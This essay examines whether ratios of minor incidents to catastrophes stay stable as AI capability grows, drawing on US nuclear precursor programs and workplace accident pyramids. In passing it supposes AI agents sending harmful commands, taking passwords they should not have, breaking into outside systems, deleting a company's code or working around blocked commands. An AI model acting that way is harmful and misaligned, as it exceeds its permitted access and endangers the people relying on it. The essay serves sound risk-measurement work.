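# Whether the ratio of minor incidents to catastrophes stays stable as AI capability grows

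## What is a precursor ratio, and what must hold for it to predict catastrophes?

A precursor ratio is the number of precursors of a given kind that occur for each catastrophe. A precursor is a lesser event that forms part of a possible path to a catastrophe but stops short of it. Engineers use these ratios to estimate the risk of disasters that are too rare to count. If ten thousand precursors occur for every catastrophe, and a thousand occur each year, a catastrophe should occur about once a decade.

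Counting disasters gives a poor estimate of how often they happen, because there are so few. *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) counts five core damage accidents (partial or full melting of a reactor's fuel) in about 15,000 reactor-years of commercial operation worldwide, three of them at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. That is a frequency of 3.3 per 10,000 reactor-years, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 to 10, and it describes a historical average rather than any particular plant today. Precursors are far more plentiful, and investigators often find them after a disaster. *Flirting with Disaster*, in Issues in Science and Technology, gives the two space shuttle losses as examples. The O-ring seals that failed on Challenger in 1986 had partly failed before, and managers had seen debris strikes on many missions before a piece of insulating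 foam pierced Columbia's heat protection.

The US nuclear regulator scores reactor faults by how close they came to core damage, and workplace safety managers have long relied on Heinrich's triangle, a supposedly fixed ratio of near misses and minor injuries to deaths. A similar ratio could be used to estimate the risk of a catastrophe from artificial intelligence, where minor incidents are common and no catastrophe has happened. This works only if we still know the ratio as AI systems become more capable.

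### The terms

The table explains the terms with an example from driving and one from an AI agent, a program that is built on a language model and acts through software tools.

| Term | Meaning | On the road | With an AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precursor | An event on a possible path to a catastrophe that stops short of it | A coach driver falls asleep and scrapes a guard rail | An agent at a power company sends a wrong command to a substation and a street goes dark |
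| Near miss | A precursor that caused no harm, though it could have | The coach drifts into the oncoming lane while it is empty | The substation rejects the command |
| Severity tier | A band of incidents of similar seriousness | Near miss, dented coach, injury, mass-casualty crash | Near miss, brief local outage, injury, months-long national blackout |
| Barrier | Anything that stops a precursor from going further | Guard rail, seat belt, lane alarm | Human approval, backup system, access limit |
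| Exposure | The amount of activity in which incidents could occur | Miles driven | Agent runs |
| Precursor ratio (R) | Precursors of a stated kind per catastrophe | Lane drifts per mass-casualty crash | Wrong commands per national blackout |
| Conditional catastrophe probability (q) | The chance that a precursor of a stated kind becomes a catastrophe | The chance that one drift ends in such a crash | The chance that one wrong command ends in such a blackout |

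In the simplest case q = 1/R, so when R falls, each precursor indicates a higher risk of catastrophe. Dividing incident counts by exposure gives rates, so 500 incidents in a million agent runs is ten times the rate of 500 in ten million.

Fields define "near miss" differently. The National Academy of Engineering's *A Note on Definitions* (2004), written for a workshop that brought together the aviation, nuclear, chemical and medical industries, reserves the term for an almost complete accident, one that needed only one more event to happen. Wheatley and colleagues give an example that fits this strict definition. At Fukushima Daini, a few miles from the plant that melted down, the same earthquake and tsunami left only one of four external power lines working, and the operators used it to keep control. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim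 (2025) define a near miss more loosely, as any event that could have caused harm but did not. The table uses the looser definition. A thousand near misses in the loose sense may carry less risk than ten in the strict sense, so two industries' ratios of near misses to disasters may measure different things.

R therefore depends heavily on which kind of incident is counted. Minarick and Kukielka (1982), in *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*, screened about 19,400 incident reports that US reactor operators filed for 1969 to 1979 and kept 169 as precursors. One severe core damage accident occurred in those years, at Three Mile Island. R was thus about 19,400 if every report counts and about 169 if only the precursors do.

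### From precursors to a catastrophe rate

Suppose precursors fall into several kinds, and kind *k* occurs *r*ₖ times a year. Each occurrence has a chance *q*ₖ of going all the way, so that kind contributes *r*ₖ × *q*ₖ expected catastrophes a year. The total is the sum over kinds:

λ = r₁q₁ + r₂q₂ + … + rₙqₙ

Expected values add whether or not the events are independent, so the formula doesn't assume independence. Every path to catastrophe must, however, pass through exactly one of the listed kinds of precursor. The overall ratio is then the total number of precursors divided by λ. With a single kind of precursor, the formula reduces to λ = r/R.

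In practice, analysts use the precursors that occurred instead of expected counts. Wheatley and colleagues add up the conditional probability of core damage for each observed precursor and divide by the reactor-years of operation. They treat the number of precursors as a Poisson variable (the standard model for counts of rare, separate events) and each probability as a random draw between zero and one, so they can put an error band on the result. Cottrell, Minarick and colleagues (1984), in *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*, had calculated the same quotient for US reactors in 1980 and 1981, but they included only precursors in which something had started an accident sequence, such as a loss of outside power, and left out broken safety equipment that engineers found during a test.

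Double counting arises when one accident path runs through several precursors. Suppose AI agents obtain a password they should not have 100 times a year. They use one in ten of these passwords to break into an outside system, which makes 10 break-ins a year, and one break-in in a hundred ends in catastrophe. The true rate is 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 catastrophes a year. An analyst who lists both precursors will correctly give the password thefts a q of 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 and the break-ins a q of 0.01. But the sum is 100 × 0.001 + 10 × 0.01 = 0.2, twice the true rate, because it counts every catastrophe on this path once under thefts and again under break-ins. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *PRA Nuclear Power Safety* gives a reactor example in which a loss of outside power also triggers a loss of normal feedwater, and the analyst must count the associated risk only once.

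The solution is to count each path at only one stage, which is easy in a toy example but hard in a plant with thousands of possible sequences. Johnson and Rasmuson (1996), in *The US NRC's accident sequence precursor program*, showed that the plain sum of conditional probabilities overestimates the rate of severe core damage. *Core damage frequency estimation using accident sequence precursor data* then compared the sum with three alternative estimators on reactor data from 1990 to 1993. Nobody knows the true frequency, so any statement about the size of the bias rests on theory. Wheatley and colleagues describe another source of overestimation. Analysts gave Three Mile Island a conditional probability of 1 because the core was damaged, but the same initial event would not end the same way every time. For example, the relief valve that stuck open could have closed.

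Overcounting distorts a trend mainly when the amount of overcounting changes, since a steady overcount inflates every year by the same proportion. If AI companies start to log five steps of each episode where they used to log one, the number of "precursors" rises fivefold even though the danger hasn't changed.

### Fewer incidents, more risk

An analyst who assumes that R stays constant can mistake a rise in risk for a fall. Suppose one generation of AI systems produces 1,000 incidents a year and R is 10,000 incidents per catastrophe. The expected number of catastrophes is then 1,000 / 10,000 = 0.1 a year. If the next generation produces 500 incidents a year, an analyst who keeps the old ratio will estimate 0.05 catastrophes a year and conclude that risk has halved. But if R has fallen to 1,000, the expected number is 500 / 1,000 = 0.5 a year. Risk has risen fivefold, and the analyst's estimate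 is too low by a factor of ten.

This increase in risk would be hard to see in the incident record. If catastrophes arrive independently, an expected 0.5 a year means about a 39% chance of at least one in a given year, up from about 10%. So in roughly three years out of five, people watching the new systems would see half as many incidents and no catastrophe. With incidents halved, R must stay at or above 5,000 to keep the risk from rising.

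The numbers are invented, but a tenfold fall in R is not exotic. Several quite ordinary changes would produce one.

### What must stay the same

If four independent barriers stand between an incident and a catastrophe, and each fails one time in ten, q is 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. Removing one barrier raises q to 1 in 1,000, and so does a shared weakness that makes two of the barriers fail together. Cottrell and colleagues acknowledged that their own method misses such shared weaknesses. They estimated the chance that two safety functions both failed by multiplying the separate failure rates, which ignores what happens when the same badly trained maintenance team looks after both. *Is Core Damage Frequency and Informative Risk Metric?* (2021) makes a related objection to reactor risk models generally: the calculations cannot represent dependence between a reactor's protections and the events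 that test them, so their results are too low. Precursor counts can partly check for dependence. The National Academy of Engineering's *The Accident Precursors Project* (2004) notes that if two failures tend to occur together, precursors that involve both will turn up more often than a model that assumes independence predicts.

The mix of precursors matters even when no single kind becomes more dangerous. If 900 of the 1,000 incidents are embarrassing mistakes with almost no chance of going further, and 100 are serious ones with a q of 1 in 1,000, the expected number of catastrophes is 0.1 and R is 10,000, as before. If developers then eliminate the embarrassing mistakes while wider use raises the serious ones to 500, the expected number of catastrophes rises to 0.5 and R falls to 1,000. The result is the same as in the halved-incidents example, but here no q has changed. Pooling different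 kinds of incidents into one ratio creates this risk, and the usual remedy is to keep a separate q for each kind.

Causal paths are harder, because the formula covers only the paths that somebody has listed. A new path to failure adds catastrophes that can't be predicted by counting the old precursors. Cottrell and colleagues left out large pipe breaks, a known contributor to reactor risk, because none had occurred in operation. Wheatley and colleagues cite a finding that 30% of the non-negligible precursors at US reactors between 2000 and 2010 fell outside the regulator's risk models. A list of paths for AI systems made today is surely much less complete, since reactors have a few standard designs and have been studied for decades.

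Reporting is the remaining condition and, unlike the others, it can change the measured R without changing the risk. If the 1,000 incidents still happen but people report only 100 of them, the apparent ratio drops from 10,000 to 1,000. Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, therefore lists consistent reporting rules and screening criteria among what a precursor program needs to compare one year with another. According to the National Academy of Engineering, a reporting threshold that is too high misses significant events, especially ones nobody anticipated, while one that is too low swamps the system with false alarms. Some industries know roughly what share of incidents they catch. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the US aviation regulator's reporting systems.

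These conditions can fail together, and R could stay constant if the effects cancel out. A fall in R could come from a lost barrier, a changed mix or less thorough reporting. Incident counts alone can't distinguish between these possibilities, so any test for a real shift needs other evidence.

### What the terms mean for AI

Wei and Heim observe that, as of July 2025, there was no agreed definition of an AI "incident". Their own definition covers near misses and "harm events", and their examples of actual harm include a $25.6 million AI-assisted fraud and a system that accidentally deleted all of a company's code. These losses are serious but far below catastrophe. "Catastrophe" here means an event in which an AI system's actions, or the help it gave to people, played a necessary part in thousands of deaths or similarly grave damage to a whole society. This cut-off is a choice, and a lower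 one would give a lower R.

By that standard, no AI catastrophe has occurred as of October 2026. R is the number of precursors divided by the number of catastrophes, and for AI the denominator is zero. R therefore has no observed value, and any quoted value comes from a model, expert judgement or another industry. The absence of catastrophes only loosely constrains R. The probability of 1,000 incidents without a catastrophe would be about 37% if R were 1,000, about 90% if R were 10,000, and close to 100% if R were ten million. Analysts can measure ratios between the lower tiers, such as minor harms per serious harm, but to extend those ratios to catastrophes they must assume that the last step resembles the earlier ones.

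The ratio's numerator, the count of minor incidents, is also a problem. The National Academy of Engineering warned that for new or immature technologies, it may be impossible to define precisely which precursors people should report. AI is clearly such a technology, and its systems change from year to year.

Asking whether R changes with capability also requires separating capability from inclination and access, which tend to change with it. Capability is what a system can accomplish, as measured by tests. Inclination is what it tends to do when not forced either way, for example whether it looks for a way around a blocked command or stops and asks. Access is what its operators let it use, such as networks, money, laboratory equipment and other people's data. An agent may be able to break into a bank, have no tendency to try, and run on a machine with no outside connection. Companies often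 change all three at once, because a more capable model is worth trusting with more access. Suppose a firm replaces its customer service model with a stronger one and in the same week lets it issue refunds without approval. If severe losses then rise relative to minor ones, the new model's ability may not be the cause, because the old model might have done just as badly without the approval requirement.

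## How do nuclear regulators estimate core damage from precursors, and did their ratio hold?

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up its Accident Sequence Precursor program in the summer of 1979, shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its analysts read the fault reports that reactor operators must file and pick out the events that moved a plant closer to core damage. They give each event a conditional core damage probability (CCDP), which is the nuclear version of q.

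The ratio did not hold across the first two periods studied. Between 1969–1979 and 1980–1981, precursors per reactor-year hardly changed, but the estimated frequency of core damage fell by a factor of 14. R, the number of precursors per core damage event, therefore rose from roughly 190 to roughly 2,700. Part of this rise comes from a single accident dropping out of the count, and part from analysts' assumptions about new safety procedures.

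### From fault report to precursor

US law requires operators to report any event that departs from the plant's licence conditions or degrades a safety function. Sattison calls compliance "virtually absolute", because NRC inspectors work permanently at every site and the penalties are severe. But in 1980 the rules usually didn't require plants to report a loss of normal feedwater, the water that carries heat away from the reactor, even though this happened more than once a year at some plants. Cottrell and colleagues had to add an estimate for these events, which makes up about a fifth of their final figure. The NRC tightened the rule in 1984 and has since required a detailed report of every event that involves an emergency shutdown.

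Engineers screen the reports in two stages. They first read a summary of each report and keep those in which a safety system failed when the plant needed it, several things failed together, or the plant behaved in a way its designers had not planned for. They also keep any event that, in their experience, could have led to severe damage. They then study the plant's design to determine whether the event disabled a whole safety function, weakened more than one, or started an accident sequence. Minarick and Kukielka studied 529 of their 19,400 reports in detail and selected the 169 precursors for 1969–1979. For 1980–1981, Cottrell and colleagues studied about 390 of 8,400 reports and kept 58. They then rechecked a random tenth of the 1981 reports, found no missed precursors, and estimated that they had caught at least 81% of the precursors.

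### One event through an event tree

An event tree is a branching diagram of what could follow an initiating event, such as the loss of outside electricity. It splits at each safeguard, with one branch for success and one for failure, so every route ends with the core either cooled or in danger. Analysts multiply the probabilities along each dangerous route and add the results.

A protection that failed during the real event should in principle get a failure probability of 1, but Cottrell and colleagues lowered this to allow for the chance that operators would have repaired the fault in time. They assigned 0.58 to a failure that looked beyond repair, 0.34 to one that someone could fix at the equipment, and 0.12 or 0.04 to one that operators could correct from the control room, depending on whether the correction was routine.

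The analysts assigned the industry's average failure rate to protections that worked or were not needed. For example, the record from 1969 to 1981 contained eight failures of auxiliary feedwater, the backup water supply to the steam generators. After allowing for repair, the analysts counted these as 2.14 failures in about 7,900 tests and real demands, or 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ per demand.

Cottrell and colleagues work through an event that occurred before the Three Mile Island accident, at a pressurized water reactor, the most common US design. The turbine tripped while a transformer was out of action, and the plant lost outside power. Plant staff could have restored it, so the analysts put the probability that it would stay out at 0.34. The reactor could not run on power from its own turbine, so it depended on its diesel generators. The routes to core damage were as follows.

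| Route after the loss of outside power | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Diesels work, auxiliary feedwater fails, operators have no other way to cool the core | 0.34 × 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ × 1.0 | 9.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Diesels fail, and auxiliary feedwater fails without them | 0.34 × 3.6 × 10⁻⁴ × 0.12 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| A relief valve opens and sticks, and a further protection fails (three routes) | Sum of the three | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
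| **CCDP** | | **1.1 × 10⁻⁴** |

The event therefore had about a 1 in 9,000 chance of ending in core damage. Most of this probability comes from one route, which depends heavily on the 1.0 in the first row. The reactor had pumps that could inject water at high pressure, which might have cooled the core without auxiliary feedwater. But before the Three Mile Island accident, the plant's procedures did not tell operators to use the pumps this way, so the analysts assumed this method would fail. For events after the accident, they put its failure probability at 0.12 or 0.34, depending on the pumps. If only this value changed, the same event would have a CCDP of 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ or 4.6 × 10⁻⁵, two to four times lower.

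Such a procedure is a real barrier to core damage, but the effect assigned to it in the calculation is a judgement, because nobody had counted how often operators succeed with it in an emergency. Part of the fall in the average conditional core damage probability (CCDP) after 1979 came from the method itself.

Many precursors involve broken equipment with no initiating event. For these, the analysts estimate the probability of an initiating event occurring while the equipment was out of action. In one example, a fault in the circuits that start emergency equipment lasted 7.5 hours. Reactors of that type suffered a lasting loss of outside power 0.0275 times a year on average, so the chance of one during those hours was 2.4 × 10⁻⁵, and the remaining protections reduced the probability of core damage to 7.2 × 10⁻⁷. If a routine test reveals a fault and nobody knows when it began, the analysts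 assume it lasted for half the time between tests.

### Adding up the events

Cottrell and colleagues estimated the frequency of core damage by adding the CCDPs of the 30 precursors that included an initiating event and dividing the sum by 135.6 reactor-years. This gave 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, which the allowance for unreported feedwater losses raised to 1.6 × 10⁻⁴.

The 58 CCDPs sum to about 0.026, and the three largest make up 65% of that. The average is about 4.5 × 10⁻⁴, nearly thirty times the median of 1.6 × 10⁻⁵. If the analysts had missed the reports of the three largest events, out of 8,400 reports, their estimate of q would have been less than half as large.

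The highest CCDP, 6.7 × 10⁻³, was for Brunswick 1 in North Carolina, where oyster shells had built up in both of the heat exchangers that remove heat after shutdown. The plant's cooling-water chlorination system had been out of service for a long time. While workers repaired one exchanger, the operators started a second pump on the other loop, and the pressure displaced a plate in the clogged exchanger that was still in use. Because the blockage was an equipment failure with no initiating event, it is excluded from the sum and affects the frequency only through the average failure rate for long-term cooling.

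The analysts estimated the frequency of "potential severe core damage", which they define as a failure to meet the minimum requirements for shutting down and cooling the reactor. A plant in that state may still escape real damage, so actual core damage is less likely, by an amount they considered extremely difficult to quantify. The denominator of R therefore counts modelled near-catastrophes, which makes R lower than it would be if they had counted only damaged cores.

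### The fall after 1979

The 1969–1979 figure of 2.3 × 10⁻³ that Sattison quotes is a revision. Minarick and Kukielka originally gave a range of 1.7 × 10⁻³ to 4.5 × 10⁻³. Cottrell and colleagues changed the repair probabilities and several of the trees. They warned readers not to compare their results with the original ones, and used a recalculated figure for the earlier period instead.

Sattison writes that the second period had about as many precursors per year as the first. That can't be right per calendar year, since 169 precursors in eleven years is about 15 a year and 58 in two years is 29. Cottrell and colleagues made the claim per reactor-year. They don't give the total reactor-years for the first period, but their other figures put it between 344 and 448. Plants that started up after 1968 had accumulated about 479 reactor-years by the end of 1981, a figure that excludes only eight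 older plants, and all US plants together accounted for 135.6 reactor-years in the last two years.

| | 1969–1979 | 1980–1981 |
|---|---|---|
| Precursors | 169 | 58 |
| Reactor-years | 344 to 448 | 135.6 |
| Precursors per reactor-year | 0.38 to 0.49 | 0.43 |
| Estimated core damage events per reactor-year | 2.3 × 10⁻³ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Implied average CCDP per precursor | 0.005 to 0.006 | 0.0004 |
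| Implied R | 160 to 210 | 2,700 |

The last two rows come from dividing the frequency by the precursor rate. They are approximate because the frequency leaves out some precursors and includes the feedwater allowance. Averaging the 58 scores directly gives a similar R of about 2,200.

The old ratio implies about 0.31 core damage events in 1980–1981, and the new estimate implies 0.02. No core damage occurred in those two years. The chance of that was 73% under the old ratio and 98% under the new estimate, so the outcome does little to distinguish between them.

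Over the longer record of 1980–1981 and 1984–1997, analysts identified about 465 precursors, and no US power reactor suffered core damage. If R had stayed at 190, the chance of no core damage would have been about 9%. The true chance is probably lower, because the program stopped counting precursors with a CCDP below one in a million in 1988, and the earlier definition would have counted more. This is mild evidence against a constant ratio, and gathering it took sixteen years of operation by the whole US fleet.

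### How much of the fall was Three Mile Island

The early estimate includes an actual accident and the later one doesn't, which would make the later estimate lower even if the plants had not changed.

In his preface to Minarick and Kukielka's report, William Cottrell, who directed the centre that ran the program, attributed about half of the original estimate to the Three Mile Island accident. If the accident also accounted for half of the revised estimate of 2.3 × 10⁻³, the other precursors contributed about 1.15 × 10⁻³, and their contribution fell roughly sevenfold.

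That share may not carry over to the revision. One accident in 448 reactor-years is 2.2 × 10⁻³, nearly the whole revised figure. If the revision still counted the accident as 1, the other 168 precursors contributed almost nothing, and the ones in 1980–1981 were no safer than the earlier ones. The revision more likely scored the accident below 1. The original estimate had other large contributors, including a cable-room fire at Browns Ferry and a loss of instrument power at Rancho Seco. Cottrell and colleagues also classed the failure of auxiliary feedwater at Three Mile Island as one that operators could correct from the control room, with only a 0.12 chance that they would fail. A sevenfold fall is therefore a reasonable guess for the other precursors, but the published figures are compatible with anything from no fall to the full fourteenfold one.

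The component failures are better evidence that barriers improved, because they don't depend on how anyone scores the accident. Cottrell and colleagues used the 1969–1979 record to predict how many failures of each kind would occur in 1980–1981. Pressurized water reactors had fewer failures than predicted in eight of nine categories. No single category had enough failures to be conclusive, but the overall pattern was significant at the 95% level. Boiling water reactors, the other US design, showed no such improvement. Two of their most reliable functions failed for the first time in the record: long-term cooling at Brunswick and emergency shutdown at Browns Ferry 3, where 76 control rods did not fully insert at the first attempt.

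Cottrell and colleagues attributed the lower CCDPs to more reliable systems, extra protective features and fewer linked failures, but asked readers to treat the decrease only as a sign of a downward trend. In the earlier preface, Cottrell was blunter about how little one accident can establish. He asked whether anyone could say, given the state of the plants in early 1979, if such accidents would happen every four years or every hundred.

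### Years that shared the same methods

The program kept changing after 1981. Analysts divided the plants into seven classes for the 1984–1986 events, revised the classes for 1987 and 1988, began to credit additional backup equipment for 1992, and adopted 75 plant-specific models for 1994. The screening rules changed too. Sattison concludes that it would be inappropriate to read overall risk trends from the program's reports. Looking for trends within shorter periods, when the methods stayed nearly the same, avoids most of this problem.

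In one such run, the share of precursors with a CCDP of at least 10⁻⁴ was 35% in 1984 (17 of 48), 16% in 1985 (10 of 63) and 18% in 1986 (6 of 34). If the true share had been constant, differences this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time, so the mix probably changed.

The average CCDP may have risen even as precursors appeared to become less dangerous. Sattison's figures put one 1985 event between 0.01 and 0.1, a band that was empty in 1984 and 1986. If every event is placed at the middle of its band on a logarithmic scale, the average CCDP is about 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ in 1984, 6 × 10⁻⁴ in 1985 and 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ in 1986, and R drops from about 5,600 to 1,700 before recovering to 4,300. The bands are wide enough that the true averages could be closer together. Still, that one event could outweigh the other 62 from 1985 combined, and an analyst who tracked only the share of serious precursors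 would have missed its effect.

The years 1988 to 1991 form a second comparable run, and 1992 is nearly comparable. By then the program was counting only precursors of at least 10⁻⁶. The share at or above 10⁻⁴ was 22%, 23% and 21% in the first three years, rose to 50% in 1991 (14 of 28), and fell to 26% in 1992. Anyone who inferred a stable ratio from the first three years would have been wrong by a factor of two in 1991, even though there was no major change in the reactors or the method.

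These counts also leave out events that the analysts found potentially significant but impractical to analyse. There were 28 such events in 1988 and 53 in 1990, when the program scored only 28 precursors. Nobody knows how they would have affected the average.

### Criticisms of the estimate

The method tends to count failures twice because the same record supplies both the events and the probabilities used to assess them. Suppose a protection faces 100 real demands and fails twice. The analysts draw 100 event trees. In two of them the protection failed, which adds 2 failures. In the other 98 it worked, but the analysts still assign it the average failure probability of 0.02, which adds 1.96. The total is almost four failures, although only two occurred.

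Cottrell and colleagues tried to measure this excess in two ways. They first calculated the frequency from average failure rates alone, treating failures as independent, and got 4.3 × 10⁻⁵, which is 3.7 times lower than their main estimate. They considered this correction too large because it ignores unusual accident paths and real links between failures. They then reviewed the eight events in which further protections had failed after the initiating event, and judged whether the failures had a common cause. This lowered the main estimate by a factor of 1.5, to 1.1 × 10⁻⁴.

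The correction could be much larger for individual events. Arkansas Nuclear One's second reactor lost outside power and had trouble with its emergency feedwater pumps in the same event. The CCDP was 6.0 × 10⁻⁴ if the two problems were linked, but the analysts decided they were probably a coincidence, which reduced it to 1.6 × 10⁻⁵. At Millstone 2, an operator's mistake cut power to many systems, and a diesel generator tripped ten minutes into the event. The analysts left the CCDP for that event unchanged at 5.1 × 10⁻³.

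Dependence also matters within a single safety system. Where an event had disabled one of two redundant trains (duplicate sets of pumps and valves), the analysts assumed that a fraction β of failures had a cause that would disable both. If each train fails with probability *A*, the whole system fails with probability

U = (1 − β)A² + βA

The analysts set β at 0.12. For auxiliary feedwater, with U = 2.7 × 10⁻⁴, this makes *A* about 0.002. Once one train has failed, the other fails with probability U/*A*, or about 0.12, which is more than fifty times *A*. When the analysts varied β from 0.03 to 0.3, the estimated frequency of core damage ranged from 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ to 2.5 × 10⁻⁴.

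The repair probabilities had a greater effect, and they rest almost entirely on engineering judgement. Setting them all at the low end of their plausible ranges gave a 1980–1981 frequency of 2.9 × 10⁻⁵, and setting them all at the high end gave one about 26 times greater. If operators had never repaired anything, the frequency would have been 2.8 × 10⁻³, higher than the revised estimate for 1969–1979. The decline between the two periods is therefore smaller than the effect of the repair assumptions. Using the same assumptions for both periods makes the comparison somewhat more reliable, but not if operators became better or worse at repairs.

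The risk analyst Vicki Bier and, separately, Johnson and Rasmuson proposed Bayesian methods to address the statistical problems. These methods start with a range of plausible values for each failure probability and update it with the record. If the whole calculation is one model, each failure is counted once, and the final frequency reflects the uncertainty in those probabilities.

The approach is most useful where the record contains no failures. Boiling water reactors have a pair of low-pressure cooling systems that never failed together in about 2,300 assumed test demands. Cottrell and colleagues assumed that the next test would fail and gave that failure a 0.34 chance of not being repaired, which put the failure probability at 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ per demand. A Bayesian estimate using a standard uninformative prior (Jeffreys's) is about 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ before any allowance for repair. The two numbers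 are close, but the Bayesian estimate also includes a distribution showing its uncertainty. With no failures in the record, that distribution depends strongly on the choice of prior.

### Comparison with plant risk models

Precursors originally gave the NRC a partly independent check on probabilistic risk assessments, the models that engineers build from a plant's design. Minarick and Kukielka compared the failure rates they estimated with those in the Reactor Safety Study, the first such assessment of US commercial reactors (1975), and found that many agreed within a factor of ten. Cottrell thought the two approaches might not differ significantly on core damage either, because the estimates were so uncertain.

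Cottrell and colleagues found that the main accident paths in the 1980–1981 precursors generally matched those in existing risk models. But about 47% of the estimated frequency for pressurized water reactors came from sequences that did not fit easily into the program's four standard event trees, so the analysts had to draw new trees. Plant owners argued that the standard trees overlooked protections particular to their plants and made some events look worse than they were.

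Plant-specific models addressed much of that complaint but made the precursor results less independent. According to NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* (2025), when analysts score an event themselves, they now run it through the regulator's standardized risk model for that plant. If the model omits a path to core damage or assumes too little dependence, the CCDP will contain the same error, so agreement between precursor results and the plant models is weaker evidence than it was in 1982.

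The program still publishes annual reports and now keeps a public database of every precursor since it began. It calls an event a precursor if the chance of core damage is at least 10⁻⁶, important at 10⁻⁴ and significant at 10⁻³. For faults that NRC inspectors have already assessed, however, the program often adopts their colour rating as its official result. Red, the highest rating, covers everything from 10⁻⁴ upwards, so a red finding could mean a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage or a 1 in 10 chance. Events at that end of the scale largely determine the average.

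## Do workplace accident pyramids keep the same proportions?

Core damage, the top tier of the reactor scale, is so rare that analysts have to use models to estimate its frequency. People die at work every week, so anyone with good records can count the deaths and minor accidents directly and check whether they stay in proportion.

The proportions vary widely between industries. In British figures, there were 126 non-injury incidents for each reportable injury in oil production and 3,569 in construction. The ratio can be much steadier within a narrow band of serious accidents. In the Netherlands, it stayed between 23 and 31 victims per death every year from 1998 to 2009. Minor incidents at a single site are a warning sign, though how informative they are depends on the hazard behind them.

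### Heinrich, Bird and their successors

In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurer, proposed that each major injury comes with 29 minor injuries and 300 incidents that hurt nobody. He drew the numbers as a triangle, which later writers turned into a pyramid. He had analysed about 50,000 incidents, according to *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018). *Pyramid Power* (Rebbitt, 2014) reports that the incidents came from an insurance company, that the original data are not available, and that Heinrich's definitions of serious and minor injuries are unclear, so nobody can confirm or refute his ratio.

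Frank Bird's 1969 ratio, 600:30:10:1, includes a tier for property damage. Bird drew on several hundred companies, but his underlying research isn't open to review either. Rebbitt lists both ratios alongside two British studies from the 1970s.

| Study | Data | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Heinrich, 1931 | About 50,000 incidents | 1 major injury : 29 minor injuries : 300 without injury |
| Bird, 1969 | Several hundred companies | 1 major injury : 10 minor injuries : 30 property damage : 600 without injury |
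| Fletcher, 1972 | 50 plants of one multinational | 1 major injury : 19 minor injuries : 175 damage or near miss |
| Tye, 1975 | 2,000 enterprises | 1 death : 3 minor injuries : 50 first aid : 80 property damage : 400 without injury |

Minor injuries per major injury range from 10 to 29, and incidents without injury range from 175 to 630 if we include Bird's property damage. Tye's ratio of three minor injuries per death is hard to believe, since British figures for 1990 show about 2,000 short-absence injuries per death. His top tier probably included serious injuries as well as deaths.

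The lower tiers of some later pyramids were not measured. Rebbitt reproduces one from ConocoPhillips Marine (2003) with 1 death, 30 lost-workday cases, 300 recordable injuries, 3,000 near misses and 300,000 "at-risk behaviors". The last two figures are labelled as estimates, and their roundness suggests that someone assumed a ratio and multiplied.

### Three claims behind the triangle

People use the triangle to argue that the proportions between tiers are fixed, that more minor incidents predict more deaths, and that minor and fatal accidents have the same causes.

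Minor incidents would predict deaths well if every site had the same ratio between them, but they can also predict deaths when the ratio varies. Suppose one factory has 100 minor injuries and a 1 in 1,000 chance of a death each year, while another has 200 minor injuries and a 1.2 in 1,000 chance. The factory with more injuries also has the higher risk of death, but it has about 167,000 injuries per expected death, compared with 100,000 at the other.

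Minor accidents can predict major ones even when the two have different causes. A site with 2,000 workers will have more cut fingers and more crane collapses than a site with 50 because more people work there. Better gloves would prevent some of the cuts, but they wouldn't stop cranes from collapsing.

Which claim matters depends on the purpose. An inspector deciding which sites to visit first needs only for minor incidents to predict serious ones. An analyst estimating a death rate from minor injuries needs to know the ratio of minor injuries to deaths. A manager trying to save lives by preventing minor injuries needs the injuries and deaths to share causes. Bird and his co-author George Germain made the strongest promise to managers. According to Rebbitt, they held in *Practical Loss Control Leadership* that preventing minor incidents would reduce serious ones proportionally.

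### Ratios across industries and years

Rebbitt's industry figures come from the Health and Safety Executive, the British workplace regulator. For each reportable injury, oil production had 4 other injuries and 126 non-injury incidents, a hospital had 10 and 195, and construction had 56 and 3,569. An oil company that used construction's ratio to estimate its reportable injuries from its non-injury incidents would underestimate them by a factor of 28.

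Ratios between neighbouring tiers vary less. Across US industries, the number of injuries and illnesses per lost-workday case ranged from 1.38 to 2.70, a roughly twofold spread. Those totals include the lost-workday cases themselves, and without them the ratio ranged from 0.38 to 1.70, a more than fourfold spread.

The British regulator also published national ratios for two periods about five years apart.

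| Per death | 1990 | 1995–96 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major injuries | 280 | 207 | −26% |
| Injuries with a longer absence (over three days) | 1,320 | 1,402 | +6% |
| Injuries with a short absence (three days or less) | 1,975 | 2,754 | +39% |

From the same two surveys, an analyst who used major injuries as the precursor would conclude that R had fallen and each injury had become a worse sign, while one who used short absences would conclude the opposite. Short-absence injuries per major injury rose from about 7 to 13. Rebbitt cautions that the definitions of minor and major injury may have varied, so some of this change could come from classification.

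Evidence from Finland is mixed. *Statistics 2005-2006*, from the Finnish trade union confederation SAK, reports that the accident rate halved between 1980 and 1996 and then levelled off, and that fatal accidents followed the same pattern. This is consistent with a roughly constant ratio. But Palukka found that between 1997 and 2001, absences of over a month stayed nearly level in construction and metal manufacturing while absences of under three days increased. The proportions have also moved the other way in construction, where the Confederation of Finnish Construction Industries lists serious accidents among those that have decreased the most.

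In the United States, injury rates have fallen much faster than death rates since the 1990s. Rebbitt cites Lessin and McQuiston, who mainly blame poor injury reporting. He also cites Mendeloff and Burns, who compared the construction industries of US states and found that those with low injury rates tended to have high death rates. If every state reported injuries equally well, this would contradict even the claim that injuries predict deaths, but it is at least as likely that some states record more of their injuries than others.

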